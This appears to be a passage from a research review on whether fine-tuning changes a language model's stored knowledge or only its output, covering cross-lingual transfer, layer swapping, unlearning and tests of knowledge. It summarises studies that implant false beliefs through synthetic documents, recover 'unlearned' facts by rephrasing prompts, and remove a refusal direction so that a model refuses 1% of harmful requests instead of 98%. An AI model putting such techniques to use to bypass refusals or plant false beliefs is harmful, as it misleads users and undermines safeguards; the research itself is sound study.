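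The gains do not depend on English being the main language of the training text. When Qwen had learned the facts in Turkish, telling it to answer English questions in Turkish added 33 points. All the other combinations improved too, though some only slightly. Russian questions about facts learned in German, for example, gained 5 points.

Another explanation requires much less sharing between languages. TOFU answers usually repeat the question. Asked for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date, the trained model begins its answer with "The full name of the fictitious author born in Kuwait City", adds the date, and only then gives the name. When it answers a German question in English, it therefore translates the question as it writes. By the time it reaches the name, its context contains the whole question in English. It can then recall the fact as it did in training,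 possibly without the German question ever retrieving it directly.

The instruction may help in the same way. Xiang and colleagues wrote it in the answer language and put it after the question, so the model reads English text just before it answers, as it did in training. Names may also link the languages, since an author's name can look the same in English and German but not in Russian or Chinese. Names cannot explain everything, though, because Turkish also uses the Latin alphabet and gained the least.

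Xiang and colleagues also compared the representations of English questions and their translations at the last token. The similarity stayed high through most layers, whichever language the model was about to use. Near the output, it fell sharply when the model was about to answer in another language and less when the instruction asked for English. This is consistent with a late bottleneck, but late representations should differ anyway when the model is preparing to write different words. Xiang and colleagues caution that high similarity does not show that the model is retrieving the same fact.

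Requiring answers of a single word or number could separate the explanations. A year of birth needs no translation, so if Qwen could not give the year when asked in German, trouble with German wording would not be the reason. If it gave the year immediately, without first writing any English, it must have retrieved the fact from the German question. Activation patching could test the same thing by copying a middle-layer vector from the English question into the German one before the model writes anything.

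### Losing the ability to write other languages

Heavy training on one output language can destroy a model's ability to produce others. Gain, Singh and Ekbal (2026), in *One Model to Translate Them All?*, trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on millions of translations between English and one of four Indian languages, with each copy trained in a single direction. They measured quality with chrF, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by comparing its short character sequences with those in a reference translation.

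| Test and training | Hindi | Bengali | Tamil | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From English, before training | 28.0 | 23.5 | 24.1 | 15.8 |
| From English, after training on English to Hindi | 54.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Into English, before training | 43.3 | 39.1 | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| Into English, after training on Hindi to English | 62.2 | 45.4 | 15.4 | 23.0 |

Fine-tuning the model to write Hindi destroyed its ability to write Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The four languages have different scripts, so chrF scores below 1 in the other three suggest that the model was writing in the wrong script, probably in Hindi whatever the request. Fine-tuning it to read Hindi did much less damage. Translation from Bengali, which is related to Hindi, improved, while translation from the unrelated Tamil and Telugu got somewhat worse.

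The contrast fits a model that shares more across languages when processing input than when producing output, but it may also have a simpler cause. The English-to-Hindi model was fine-tuned on 10.1 million examples, all with Hindi as the correct output, so nothing in training reinforced following the instruction's choice of language. Fine-tuning on a mixture of output languages avoids this, and a joint model that Gain and colleagues trained on all four scored 28.8 to 49.6.

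The researchers also merged the separately trained models by combining their weight changes. When all four models translated into English, the merged models averaged 46 to 49, well above the original model's 32. When each translated into a different language, the best merging method averaged 23.7, hardly above the original's 22.9, and another scored only 5.0. Gain and colleagues found that the trained models activate mostly the same neurons but reshape the upper layers in incompatible ways. They also report that restoring the upper layers trained for the desired output language improved translation, which they consider preliminary support for models that choose their upper layers according to the language.

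### Maths from one model and language from another

If skills and languages depend on different layers, it should be possible to train them separately and then combine the layers. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 3.1 8B in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*. They trained one copy on English maths problems and another on general instructions, with no maths, in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

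Language training mainly changed the attention matrices in the first and last few layers, and barely changed the MLPs except near the output. Maths training left the first half of the model almost unchanged, and changed both attention and MLPs in the second half. The maths model kept its improvement when the researchers restored the original weights in its first five and last two layers. Choosing which weights to restore by how much they had changed worked less well, because the model then needed at least 70% to 80% of the updates to keep its improvement.

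They therefore built a combined model that took the lowest three to five layers, and up to two of the highest, from the language model and the rest from the maths model. Averaging a few layers on either side of each join made no significant difference.

The test was MGSM, which contains 250 school maths problems in each language. The scores are averages over three training runs, or over the nine possible pairs of runs for the combined model in its default arrangement:

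| Language | Original | Language training | English maths training | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.5 |

Training on English maths problems raised the English score by 10.2 points, from 56.0 to 66.2, and raised Bengali and Japanese by 9.1 each, Telugu by 8.1 and Swahili by 4.7. Most of the improvement therefore reached other languages without the swap. The researchers chose the three maths runs partly by their average over all languages, which may exaggerate the gains, but they are much larger than any gain Qwen made with the TOFU facts. A method for solving problems may carry over more easily than a new fact, because learning a method mostly strengthens steps that the model can already carry out in several languages, whereas the model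 has never connected an invented author with anything.

Swapping layers added 2.9 points in Swahili and 2.6 in Telugu, where Llama was weakest. It lowered the Bengali score slightly and the Japanese score by 4.2 points. Bandarkar and colleagues suspect that their Japanese training had not improved the model's Japanese much, so swapping in the layers it produced could not help much. The best arrangement for each language scored slightly higher than the default, but choosing it after seeing the scores biases the comparison in the method's favour.

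Training on Swahili and maths together gave an average of 32.1%, almost the same as the combined models' average. The best of nine combined models scored 36.4%, against 32.8% for the best of three jointly trained models. But a single score near 32% on 250 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, so the best of nine will often be several points above the average by chance.

In a follow-up, Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the experiment on four instruction-tuned models, with Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The average scores under full fine-tuning were close together:

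| Training | Average over the three languages |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| English maths only | 19.6 |
| Target language only | 20.3 |
| Both, mixed in one run | 20.4 |
| Both in one run, each training its own layers or components | 21.0 |
| Separate runs, then swapped layers | 21.5 |

Swapping again gave the best results, but by a small margin. Bandarkar and Peng tried three ways of dividing the weights between maths and language and usually reported the best of the three, which gave swapping an advantage over ordinary mixing. English maths training raised scores in the other languages by only 0.6 points, far less than in the first study. However, it raised the English score by only 1.7 points, to 80.1, so there was little gain to transfer.

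They also froze some of the models' layers during the English maths training. Freezing the lowest eight and highest four layers gave 79.8 on the English problems, close to the score from full training. Training only those outer layers gave 78.2, slightly below the score before training. The differences are small, but they agree with the earlier finding that GSM8K improves more when middle layers can change.

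The combined models work, so middle layers trained on English maths can use what layers trained on Swahili pass to them. This is less surprising given that both copies came from the same base model and were trained only briefly. Bandarkar and colleagues give this as the likely reason why averaging at the joins did not matter. Almost any exchange of layers between such similar models might work. Comparing the swap with its reverse, which would take the middle layers from the language model and the outer layers from the maths model, would show how much the result depends on which layers come from which model. Training the two copies for longer, so that they differed more, would be a harder test of whether their layers can work together.

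### Bringing translations closer together

Another way to test the role of the middle layers is to make their representations more alike across languages and see whether training carries over better. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Liu and Niehues (2025) first measured how alike these representations already are in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each of 1,190 ordered pairs of languages, they took a sentence in one language and checked whether its translation was the closest match among 997 sentences in the other. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers but below 50% on average. For languages with little training text, it was less than half that average.

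Languages with better matching also gained more from training in other languages. Liu and Niehues trained the models on examples in five widely spoken languages to pick out details such as times and places from spoken-style commands, then tested them in other languages. The correlation between matching and gains was strong in both models, but it does not show that one causes the other, because languages with more pretraining text probably have both better matching and better performance.

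Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed Llama's matching accuracy on the languages in this task, from 39.1% to 39.4%, although the training examples were in five languages. This agrees with the small changes that Harrasse and colleagues saw in the middle layers of their model, which is 45 times smaller than Llama.

Liu and Niehues then alternated normal training steps with steps that pull translations together at layer 16 of Llama's 32. If $h_s$ is the average vector of an English sentence, $h_t$ that of its translation and $h_v$ that of any candidate in the same batch, the loss is

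$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_t)/\tau)}{\sum_v \exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_s,h_v)/\tau)}$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close scores. Suppose the translation has a similarity of 0.9 and the only other candidate 0.8. With $\tau = 0.1$, the translation gets 73% of the total and the loss is 0.31. The loss falls when the translation stands out from the other sentences, so high similarity between everything is no help.

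They aligned English with Welsh, Javanese, Japanese, Swahili and Tagalog, using a few hundred sentence pairs for the languages with less text. The scores below are F1, out of 100:

| Languages tested | Llama 3, before and after alignment | Qwen2.5, before and after alignment |
|---|---|---|
| The 5 with task examples | 76.6 → 77.0 | 76.3 → 77.0 |
| All 15 without task examples | 60.2 → 61.7 | 53.5 → 55.3 |
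| The 5 aligned ones among those 15 | 51.7 → 55.5 | 41.6 → 46.5 |

Almost all the benefit went to the aligned languages, and the other ten gained only 0.4 points on average. Five languages in non-Latin scripts, among them Greek, Hindi and Thai, gained only 0.5, perhaps because the tokenizer splits their words badly, so the average over tokens represents the sentence poorly. The gain also depended on a language's starting level. In Llama, aligning Arabic, Spanish, Russian and Chinese raised their scores by 0.7 points, while aligning Greek, Hindi, Thai and Turkish instead raised theirs by 1.1.

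The method works less well on longer texts. When the task was to extract names from passages and list them in a structured format, alignment raised scores by 1.0 point for Danish and Swedish but lowered them by 1.0 for the languages with task examples, mainly because Chinese fell by 2.2.

The evidence that the middle is the right place for alignment is mixed. Aligning layer 8 of Llama instead of layer 16 gave an average of 58.0 across the 15 languages, below the 60.2 without alignment. But aligning the last layer gave 62.0, slightly above the 61.7 for layer 16, with less even gains across languages. Aligning the last layer improved the matching of translations mainly in that layer, whereas aligning layer 16 also improved it in several earlier layers. Better matching in the middle was therefore not necessary for a higher average.

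Qwen's results raise the same doubt. On the task with commands, its matching accuracy did not improve (20.9% to 20.5%), but its scores in the aligned languages rose by 4.9 points, more than Llama's. In a separate translation task, matching accuracy rose from 38.8% to 75.6%, but a learned measure of translation quality stayed the same in the languages without training examples. Some test sentences overlapped with the translation data, which may have inflated the matching scores. Qwen may also have improved on the commands simply because it saw a little more Welsh and Swahili. Training on the same sentences without pulling the translations together would show how much of the gain comes from the extra text.

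## How to tell a change in knowledge from a change in output

In the TOFU experiments, Qwen's answers to German questions appeared to show much less knowledge when they had to be in German than when they could be in English. Any test of a fine-tuned model can mislead in a similar way, because fine-tuning may change the model's answers without changing its knowledge.

A change in knowledge alters every use of a fact, whereas a change in output alters only whether and how the model says it. For example, a developer might fine-tune three copies of a model that knows the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The developer trains copy A to decline questions about where the tower is, copy B to answer "Rome" to one particular question, and copy C on thousands of varied documents that all place the tower in Rome.

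| Request | Copy A | Copy B | Copy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the Eiffel Tower? | Declines | Rome | Rome |
| What language do people speak near the Eiffel Tower? | French | French | Italian |
| Plan a walk from the Eiffel Tower | Along the Seine | Along the Seine | Along the Tiber |

The first question isn't enough to tell copy B from copy C. In copy B, training may only have taught the late layers to produce "Rome" after that question, while the middle layers still link the tower to Paris. The other two requests don't trigger the new response, so copy B answers them from the old fact.

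Real models often fall between B and C, with some uses of a fact changed and others not. The evidence needed also depends on the developer's aim. If the aim is to remove a fact, the removal has failed if the model still uses the fact reliably in even one kind of task. One correct answer is weak evidence that a developer has succeeded in teaching a fact, since copy B could give that answer too.

### What each test can prove

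| Test | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the question | Whether a change goes beyond the trained wording | A model can hold a fact and still fail a new form of question |
| Asking in another language | Whether a change goes beyond one language's words | The model may write the other language badly |
| Multi-step use | Whether the model can combine the fact with others | The base model may fail the same test |
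| Reading middle layers | Whether information about the fact is present there | Later layers may not use it |
| Replacing layers or activations | Which changes cause the new behaviour | The replacement may bring the fact with it |
| Brief retraining | Whether the model recovers a fact faster than it could learn it | The retraining may teach the fact again |

For rephrasing, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, use a score that compares the probability of the new answer before and after an edit:

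$$\text{paraphrase score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If an edit raises the probability of "Rome" on a reworded prompt from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is 0.5. The reworded prompts always keep the subject's name, so a model that has only learned to output "Rome" after "Eiffel Tower" can score well.

A model may fail a reworded question about a fact it has stored. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes a model that memorised biographies with over 99% accuracy on the first token of each fact. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it could answer almost no questions about the other half. Accuracy on the other half improved when varied versions of the biographies were added to the pretraining text. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) proves a similar limit for a very simple model. Fine-tuning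 does not have to cover every stored fact, but it must cover enough of the sentence patterns through which the model learned them. Otherwise, the model cannot recall some facts in the new format.

Multi-step tests need the base model as a comparison, because a model may be unable to build on a fact even before fine-tuning. Mehri and Schütze (2026) call such facts inert in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They assigned a random animal to each continent, such as a crab to Europe, and trained models on the animals of some places without explaining the rule. If a model could build on its knowledge that Paris and Munich are both in Europe, it should answer "crab" for Munich after learning "crab" for Paris.

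Mehri and Schütze did this for 70 relations in 11 models. Before fine-tuning, they also measured how accurately a linear classifier could read the original answer, such as "Europe", from the model's representation of each place. Within each model, the classifier's accuracy correlated with success on the new task at 0.87 to 0.92. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model recalled the original facts and for three other factors. Reading a model's representation can therefore reveal more about whether the model can build on a fact than asking it for the fact.

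Brief retraining also needs a comparison with a similar model that never knew the facts. If a model recovers a supposedly forgotten fact after five training steps and the comparison model needs many more to learn it, this suggests that much of the fact survived. A stricter version retrains the model on some of the forgotten facts and tests it on others that don't appear in the retraining data.

### The case that fine-tuning mostly changes output

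According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* summarises two supporting studies. Zhou and colleagues found in 2023 that about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to turn a base model into a capable assistant. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that fine-tuning mostly shifted the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

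The small number of examples shows that a base model needs little training to behave like an assistant. It leaves open whether fine-tuning can add knowledge, because the examples were not chosen to teach new facts. The TOFU data does contain new facts, and both Qwen and Gemma learned them, at least in the training language.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) made this idea more precise in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They define a model as having a capability if a linear readout at some layer gives the right result for every relevant input, whatever the model finally outputs. They found that fine-tuning a model with an original capability $f$ often produces $g(f(x))$, where $g$ is a small transformation they call a wrapper.

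In one experiment, a small transformer built to count one letter was fine-tuned to count another. In many of the training strings, the second count exceeded the first by a fixed number. If the difference is 2 and a string contains three a's and five b's, the model can get the right count of b's by counting the a's and adding 2, where the addition is the wrapper. A model that does this would still answer 5 on a string with three a's and nine b's.

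Jain and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned model still had its original capability. Removing a few weights or neurons often made the model count the first letter again, and a linear classifier could still predict the old count from its activations. Retraining on part of the original data restored the old behaviour within a few steps. They found similar results in models trained on artificial grammars, and supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

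These results are convincing for the cases they cover, because the researchers knew exactly which capability each model started with. But a counting procedure differs from a fact, and because the old and new counts differed by a fixed amount, the old procedure was still useful after fine-tuning. The researchers also used learning rates typical of fine-tuning, often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining, and more aggressive training might damage the original capability.

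In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on full-sized chat models. They compared the base, supervised fine-tuned and final instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the true statement into the false one, one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far this shifted the model's output towards "TRUE".

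In the Llama models, the maps of influential positions before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because Du and colleagues set the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so positions with little effect in both models match exactly. The largest difference at a single position reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The maps show where information about a fact affects the answer but not what that information is, so a model that had learned that Paris is in Italy might use the same positions.

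Copying activations between models tests the content more directly. Copying them from the base model into the fine-tuned models almost always worked, but copying them the other way often failed. Du and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models can still use the original representations of facts but have also developed new ones.

Fine-tuning changed refusal much more than it changed how the models represent truth. Du and colleagues estimated a refusal direction in each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Removing the instruction-tuned Llama's own direction reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's direction from the same Llama reduced it only to 95%. A classifier trained to recognise true statements in the base model worked about as well in the fine-tuned models as classifiers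 trained on those models directly.

The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts this combination of stable facts and a new way of refusing. But the tests used ordinary true statements, which there was no reason for the training to contradict. They show that instruction tuning usually leaves such facts unchanged, without showing what happens when a developer tries to change one.

### Unlearning that leaves the facts behind

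Unlearning does set out to change facts. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked which parts of a model produce its effect. They applied two unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B-Chat and OLMo-7B, using ten well-known concepts for each model. They then restored parts of the original model, five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of its behaviour came back:

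$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{restored}, \text{original})}{\mathrm{MSE}(\text{unlearned}, \text{original})}$$

MSE is the mean squared difference between two models' logits over the next 30 tokens. If unlearning produces an MSE of 4 and restoring some layers reduces it to 1, the recovery is 0.75.

Hong and colleagues restored the MLPs' value vectors separately from the coefficients that set how strongly each vector counts:

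| What they restored | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors, at any depth | Below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, in middle or late layers | Above 0.3 in one setting and 0.4 in the other |
| MLP coefficients, in the last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | Above 0.9 at best |

They conclude that unlearning leaves the knowledge in the value vectors and changes how the model retrieves it. The result for the value vectors is clear, since restoring them made almost no difference, but two steps in the rest of the argument are weaker.

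The restored coefficients come from the original model's run on the same question, so they already reflect its knowledge. Copying them into the last layers could bring back the answer even if the unlearned model had lost the fact completely. A value vector is also only part of a fact. Suppose one vector makes "Paris" more likely, and the model uses it for the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre and the capital of France. If training stops mentions of the tower from activating that vector in any context, the model has lost the link between the tower and Paris, even though the vector is intact.

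*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) avoids the problem of borrowed activations by changing only the prompt. The researchers tested six unlearning methods on three models and three benchmarks, and found that unlearning appeared to work by disrupting the model's focus on keywords in the question. Emphasising those keywords recovered much of the "forgotten" knowledge without changing the weights. This is stronger evidence that the facts had survived, because the test used nothing from the original model. Methods that prevented this recovery tended to ruin the model's general performance.

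Ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally stop a model from stating facts it still stores. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (2024) found that models fine-tuned to answer questions about little-known facts were less accurate than models fine-tuned on well-known ones, even though they had seen all the facts in pretraining. The paper proves that fine-tuning on little-known facts can lead a model to ignore the name in a question and give a generic answer, even when its weights encode the right one.

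### The case that fine-tuning can change knowledge

If fine-tuning only changed output, a model could repeat a newly taught fact but not reason from it. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, show that models can do both. They taught OLMo-7B invented facts in one of two forms and tested conclusions that never appeared in the training data:

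- After learning "John Doe lives in Tokyo", the model had to say which language people speak in John Doe's city. The new fact is the first step and Tokyo's language is the second.
- After learning "The mayor of Tokyo is John Doe", the model had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple. The temple's location is the first step and the new fact is the second.

The researchers then repeated the training with some of the 32 layers frozen. They ranked the possible answers by probability and recorded the average position of the right one, where 0 is the top:

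| Frozen layers | "Lives in" fact | Language conclusion | "Mayor" fact | Temple conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| First 24 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Last 8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 6.6 |
| All | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The model learned the stated facts perfectly whichever layers were trained, but what it could infer from them depended on which layers those were, because the steps of an inference happen in order. For the language question, the lower layers have to get from "John Doe" to Tokyo early enough for the upper layers to get from Tokyo to Japanese. If only the last eight layers have learned where he lives, the model reaches Tokyo too late. For the temple question, the lower layers get from the temple to Tokyo, and the upper layers then need to know Tokyo's mayor. If only the lower layers have learned who the mayor is, that fact comes too early to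 be used, because the prompt never mentions Tokyo and the model hasn't inferred it yet.

These results meet much of the definition of a change in knowledge, because the model combines the new fact with old ones. They also show that a model can use a fact for one purpose and not for another. However, the model made these inferences reliably only at certain learning rates, which the researchers selected for the analysis.

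Feng and colleagues also found that further training can change how a model uses facts. They paired cities with animals and taught the model two made-up verbs, so that "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". The model could later infer the animal for new people if it saw the "dax" facts before their implications or mixed with them, but mostly could not if it saw the implications first. It seems to learn a general rule, rather than a fact about one person or a style of answer, by training on the consequences of facts it already knows.

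In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) looked for the weights that hold a new fact. They fine-tuned four models on invented film casts, then ran the base model with fine-tuned weights switched in at chosen token positions. Unlike activation patching, this method keeps the incoming residual stream and changes only how the model processes it. They counted an answer as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

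Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token restored nearly all of the fine-tuned performance, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. The model can therefore attach the new information to the actor as it reads the name, or retrieve it just before answering. In some cases, either was enough on its own.

To find where the second route gets its information, Nief and colleagues compared two fine-tuned versions of each model. Both had seen sentences about the actors, but only one had seen each pair of names in both orders. Models usually fail to infer "B starred with A" from "A starred with B", so only that version knew the facts in the order the test required. In Gemma and Llama, copying its MLPs and attention output matrices from the last quarter of the layers into the other version, only at the last token, restored most of the performance.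 Those late weights must contain information about particular pairs of actors, because the other version had already learned the form of the sentence.

The experiments tested only single facts, so they cannot show whether a model can use a fact retrieved this way in further reasoning. The late route was much weaker in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and both routes were weaker when Gemma learned from real Wikipedia articles about films.

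### How deeply a model believes a new fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a much wider range of uses. They tried to make Llama 3.3 70B Instruct believe 24 false claims, including that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared a persuasive system prompt, direct editing of selected weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true.

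The researchers tested whether the model used the claim without a reminder. For the cake example, the model might write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The researchers also challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text based on the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns.

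Fine-tuned models used most of the claims in their work and defended them when challenged. Direct editing did poorly throughout. The prompted model also used the claims but often abandoned them when challenged, and a classifier trained to recognise true statements labelled many of the prompted claims as true. Prompting is a useful control because it changes no weights and so cannot alter what the model has stored. Neither widespread use of a claim nor an ordinary truth classifier is therefore enough to show that stored knowledge has changed.

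The method worked less well for claims that contradict basic science or history. A model trained to treat an inverse cube law of gravity as true used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The training had therefore changed how the model handled the claim in some tasks but not in others.

Slocum and colleagues also searched for any linear difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Their classifiers detected most of the false claims but missed every invented event set after the model's training cutoff and three of the five set before it. Detection does not prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because a classifier might pick up traces of the synthetic documents' wording, which expressed surprise more often than ordinary web text does.

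This is the best evidence that fine-tuning can change knowledge, because the tests cover so many uses. But the researchers left out answers that their judge, another language model, labeled ambiguous, and they did not establish which layers carried the new beliefs.

The variety of the training text may explain why these models did so much better than Qwen with the TOFU facts. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents helped models apply a claim in new contexts more than training on paraphrases of a single description, which agrees with the earlier result on biographies. The models also differ in size, and many of the claims concerned subjects that Llama already had a lot of information about, so variety is probably not the whole explanation.

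### Why late change does not mean output-only change

Fine-tuning usually changes the activations most near the output, which makes it tempting to conclude that it has changed only how the model expresses what it knows. That conclusion needs several assumptions:

- The large change in late activations comes from the late layers' own weights.
- Smaller changes in the lower layers have little effect on behaviour.
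- Late layers only put answers into words and hold no facts.

None of these holds in general. Differences from lower layers can accumulate, so the late activations can change even if the late weights do not. A small change can also have a large effect, as in the models where one added vector was enough to cause broad misalignment. Nuti and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also alter the hidden states a lot without visibly changing the next-token prediction.

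The assumption about late layers conflicts with the experiments on new facts. Nief and colleagues found information about particular actors in the last quarter of the layers. When Feng and colleagues trained only the last eight layers, the model could still work out who was mayor of the temple's city, and did so better than after full fine-tuning. Those layers had learned a fact the model could reason with, not just a phrase it could repeat.

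Knowing where the base model holds a fact does not show whether fine-tuning changed the model's knowledge or only its output, either. Hase and colleagues located 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using causal tracing, which restores clean activations after noise has disrupted the input. They then replaced each fact with a false one using ROME, an editing method that changes a single MLP matrix, and tried the edit in various layers.

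The benefit of restoring activations at a layer barely predicts how well editing that layer works, although it should if facts have to be edited where they are stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between this benefit and editing success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the location of the fact raised this only to 94.8%.

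The first figure probably depends heavily on one layer. ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation may be the difference between the last layer and the rest. But the location of the fact was also a poor guide to editing success in the other experiments. The choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation there on average, and knowing the fact's location explained at most another 3.2% across four editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact.

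Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some happen to do so. An edit to a layer that does not store the fact can then override the original information as it passes through the residual stream. So changing a model's output about a fact does not show where the fact was stored or that the old information is gone.

Feng and colleagues accept that edits in many places can change a direct answer, but argue that location still matters for what the model can infer. The two findings are compatible because they concern different uses of a fact. Hase and colleagues scored answers to a prompt, to rewordings of it and to similar prompts about other subjects, but did not test multi-step conclusions. Their facts were short English statements, and GPT-J is small by current standards.

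If training leaves the embeddings and the first 24 layers unchanged, the model has lost no information through layer 24. But it may have lost facts that it previously retrieved only in later layers, and it may have learned new ones there.

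## Unlearning across languages as a test of where knowledge sits

If languages share one representation of a fact in the middle layers, removing the fact there should remove it in every language. Making the answer less likely near the output, however, should mostly affect the language of the unlearning data. A developer can therefore get evidence about where unlearning took effect by unlearning a fact in English and then asking about it in German.

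The test is not conclusive, because different changes can produce the same answers. Suppose a model knows where an invented novelist was born, and training on English questions stops it from naming the birthplace in English:

| What the training did | German question | Does the fact survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Removed the fact from the shared middle layers | Fails | No |
| Taught the shared middle layers to signal a refusal | Fails | Yes |
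| Made the English answer less likely near the output | Works | Yes |
| Stopped the early layers from recognising the English question | Works | Yes |
| Removed the English copy of a fact that the model also stores in German | Works | In German only |

If a model trained to forget a fact in English also fails to recall it in German, this shows that training changed something the two languages share, but not that the fact is gone from the model. If the model can still recall the fact in German, that is evidence against removal from a shared store, but it does not prove that the change is near the output.

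### How far forgetting spreads from one language

Xiang and colleagues ran this test on the models that had learned about TOFU's invented authors. They used DPO to make the model prefer an answer such as "I'm not sure" to the correct one for questions about two of these authors. They repeated the unlearning with five different pairs of authors.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. It covers only questions in the language Qwen had learned the facts in, because its scores in the other languages were 16 or lower from the start.

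| Facts learned and tested in | Score before | Change after unlearning in English | Chinese | German | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −7 | −17 | −13 | −16 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | −77 | +2 | +2 | +6 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −3 | −86 | −10 | −8 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −6 | −11 | −90 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −17 | −29 | −16 | −95 |

Unlearning works well in the language in which the model learned the facts, and usually much less well in any other. One exception is the model that had learned the facts in Turkish. It scored only 11 on English questions, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Blocking English words near the output could not have caused this drop. Xiang and colleagues suggest that English questions reach the same internal representations as Turkish ones, even when the model cannot put the answer into English.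 In support, they found that unlearning spread further between two languages when telling the model to answer in the language of the facts had helped more (a correlation of 0.50 over 20 language pairs).

If the model has learned to refuse when it sees the authors' names, shared spellings of those names could explain part of the pattern. Consistent with this, unlearning in English had a large effect on German and Turkish, which also use the Latin alphabet, a small effect on Russian and no effect on Chinese.

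Names cannot explain the results for Gemma2-9B, where unlearning in English lowered the Russian score by 60 points and the Chinese score by 42. Gemma had also transferred newly learned facts between languages better than Qwen, so a model that shares facts more widely across languages may also forget them more widely. However, the Gemma figures come from a single run.

When Qwen had learned the facts in all five languages, it scored at least 92 in each, high enough for forgetting to be measurable in every language. Unlearning in English then lowered the scores by 88 points in English, 49 in Turkish, 45 in German, 19 in Russian and 8 in Chinese.

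Unlearning in several languages together spread much further. Unlearning in English, German or Turkish alone lowered the Chinese score by 8 points or less, but unlearning in all three lowered it by 58 and the Russian score by 63. Scores for the other authors fell by no more than 2 points, so general damage was not the cause. Training that has to work in three languages may favour one shared change over three separate ones. But these runs also had three times as many examples of what to forget, and the effect on Chinese varied widely between pairs of authors.

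Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, found that forgetting spread less between languages in Aya-Expanse 8B. They taught the model the TOFU facts in ten languages, then applied three unlearning methods in one language at a time. Forgetting stayed mostly in the language of the unlearning data, and the three methods gave similar patterns. In one example, after unlearning in English, the model invented a literary prize for an author when answering in English but still named the correct one, the Prix Goncourt, in French. After unlearning in French, it again got the prize wrong in English, and its French answer broke down into repeated fragments of the author's name.

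Because the model was trained on every fact in ten languages, it may have stored some facts more than once. Unlearning a fact in one language could then have actually removed one copy, so these results are weak evidence for a change near the output.

The measure also makes some large effects look moderate. Farashah and colleagues compare the geometric mean probability per token of the correct answer before and after unlearning. With one method, unlearning in English reduced this mean in Russian to 0.38 of its earlier value, which they call a moderate effect. For a 20-token answer, that ratio means the probability of the whole answer falls to about one 250-millionth of its earlier value ($0.38^{20}$). Unlearning in Russian had a larger effect on English, with a ratio of 0.20.

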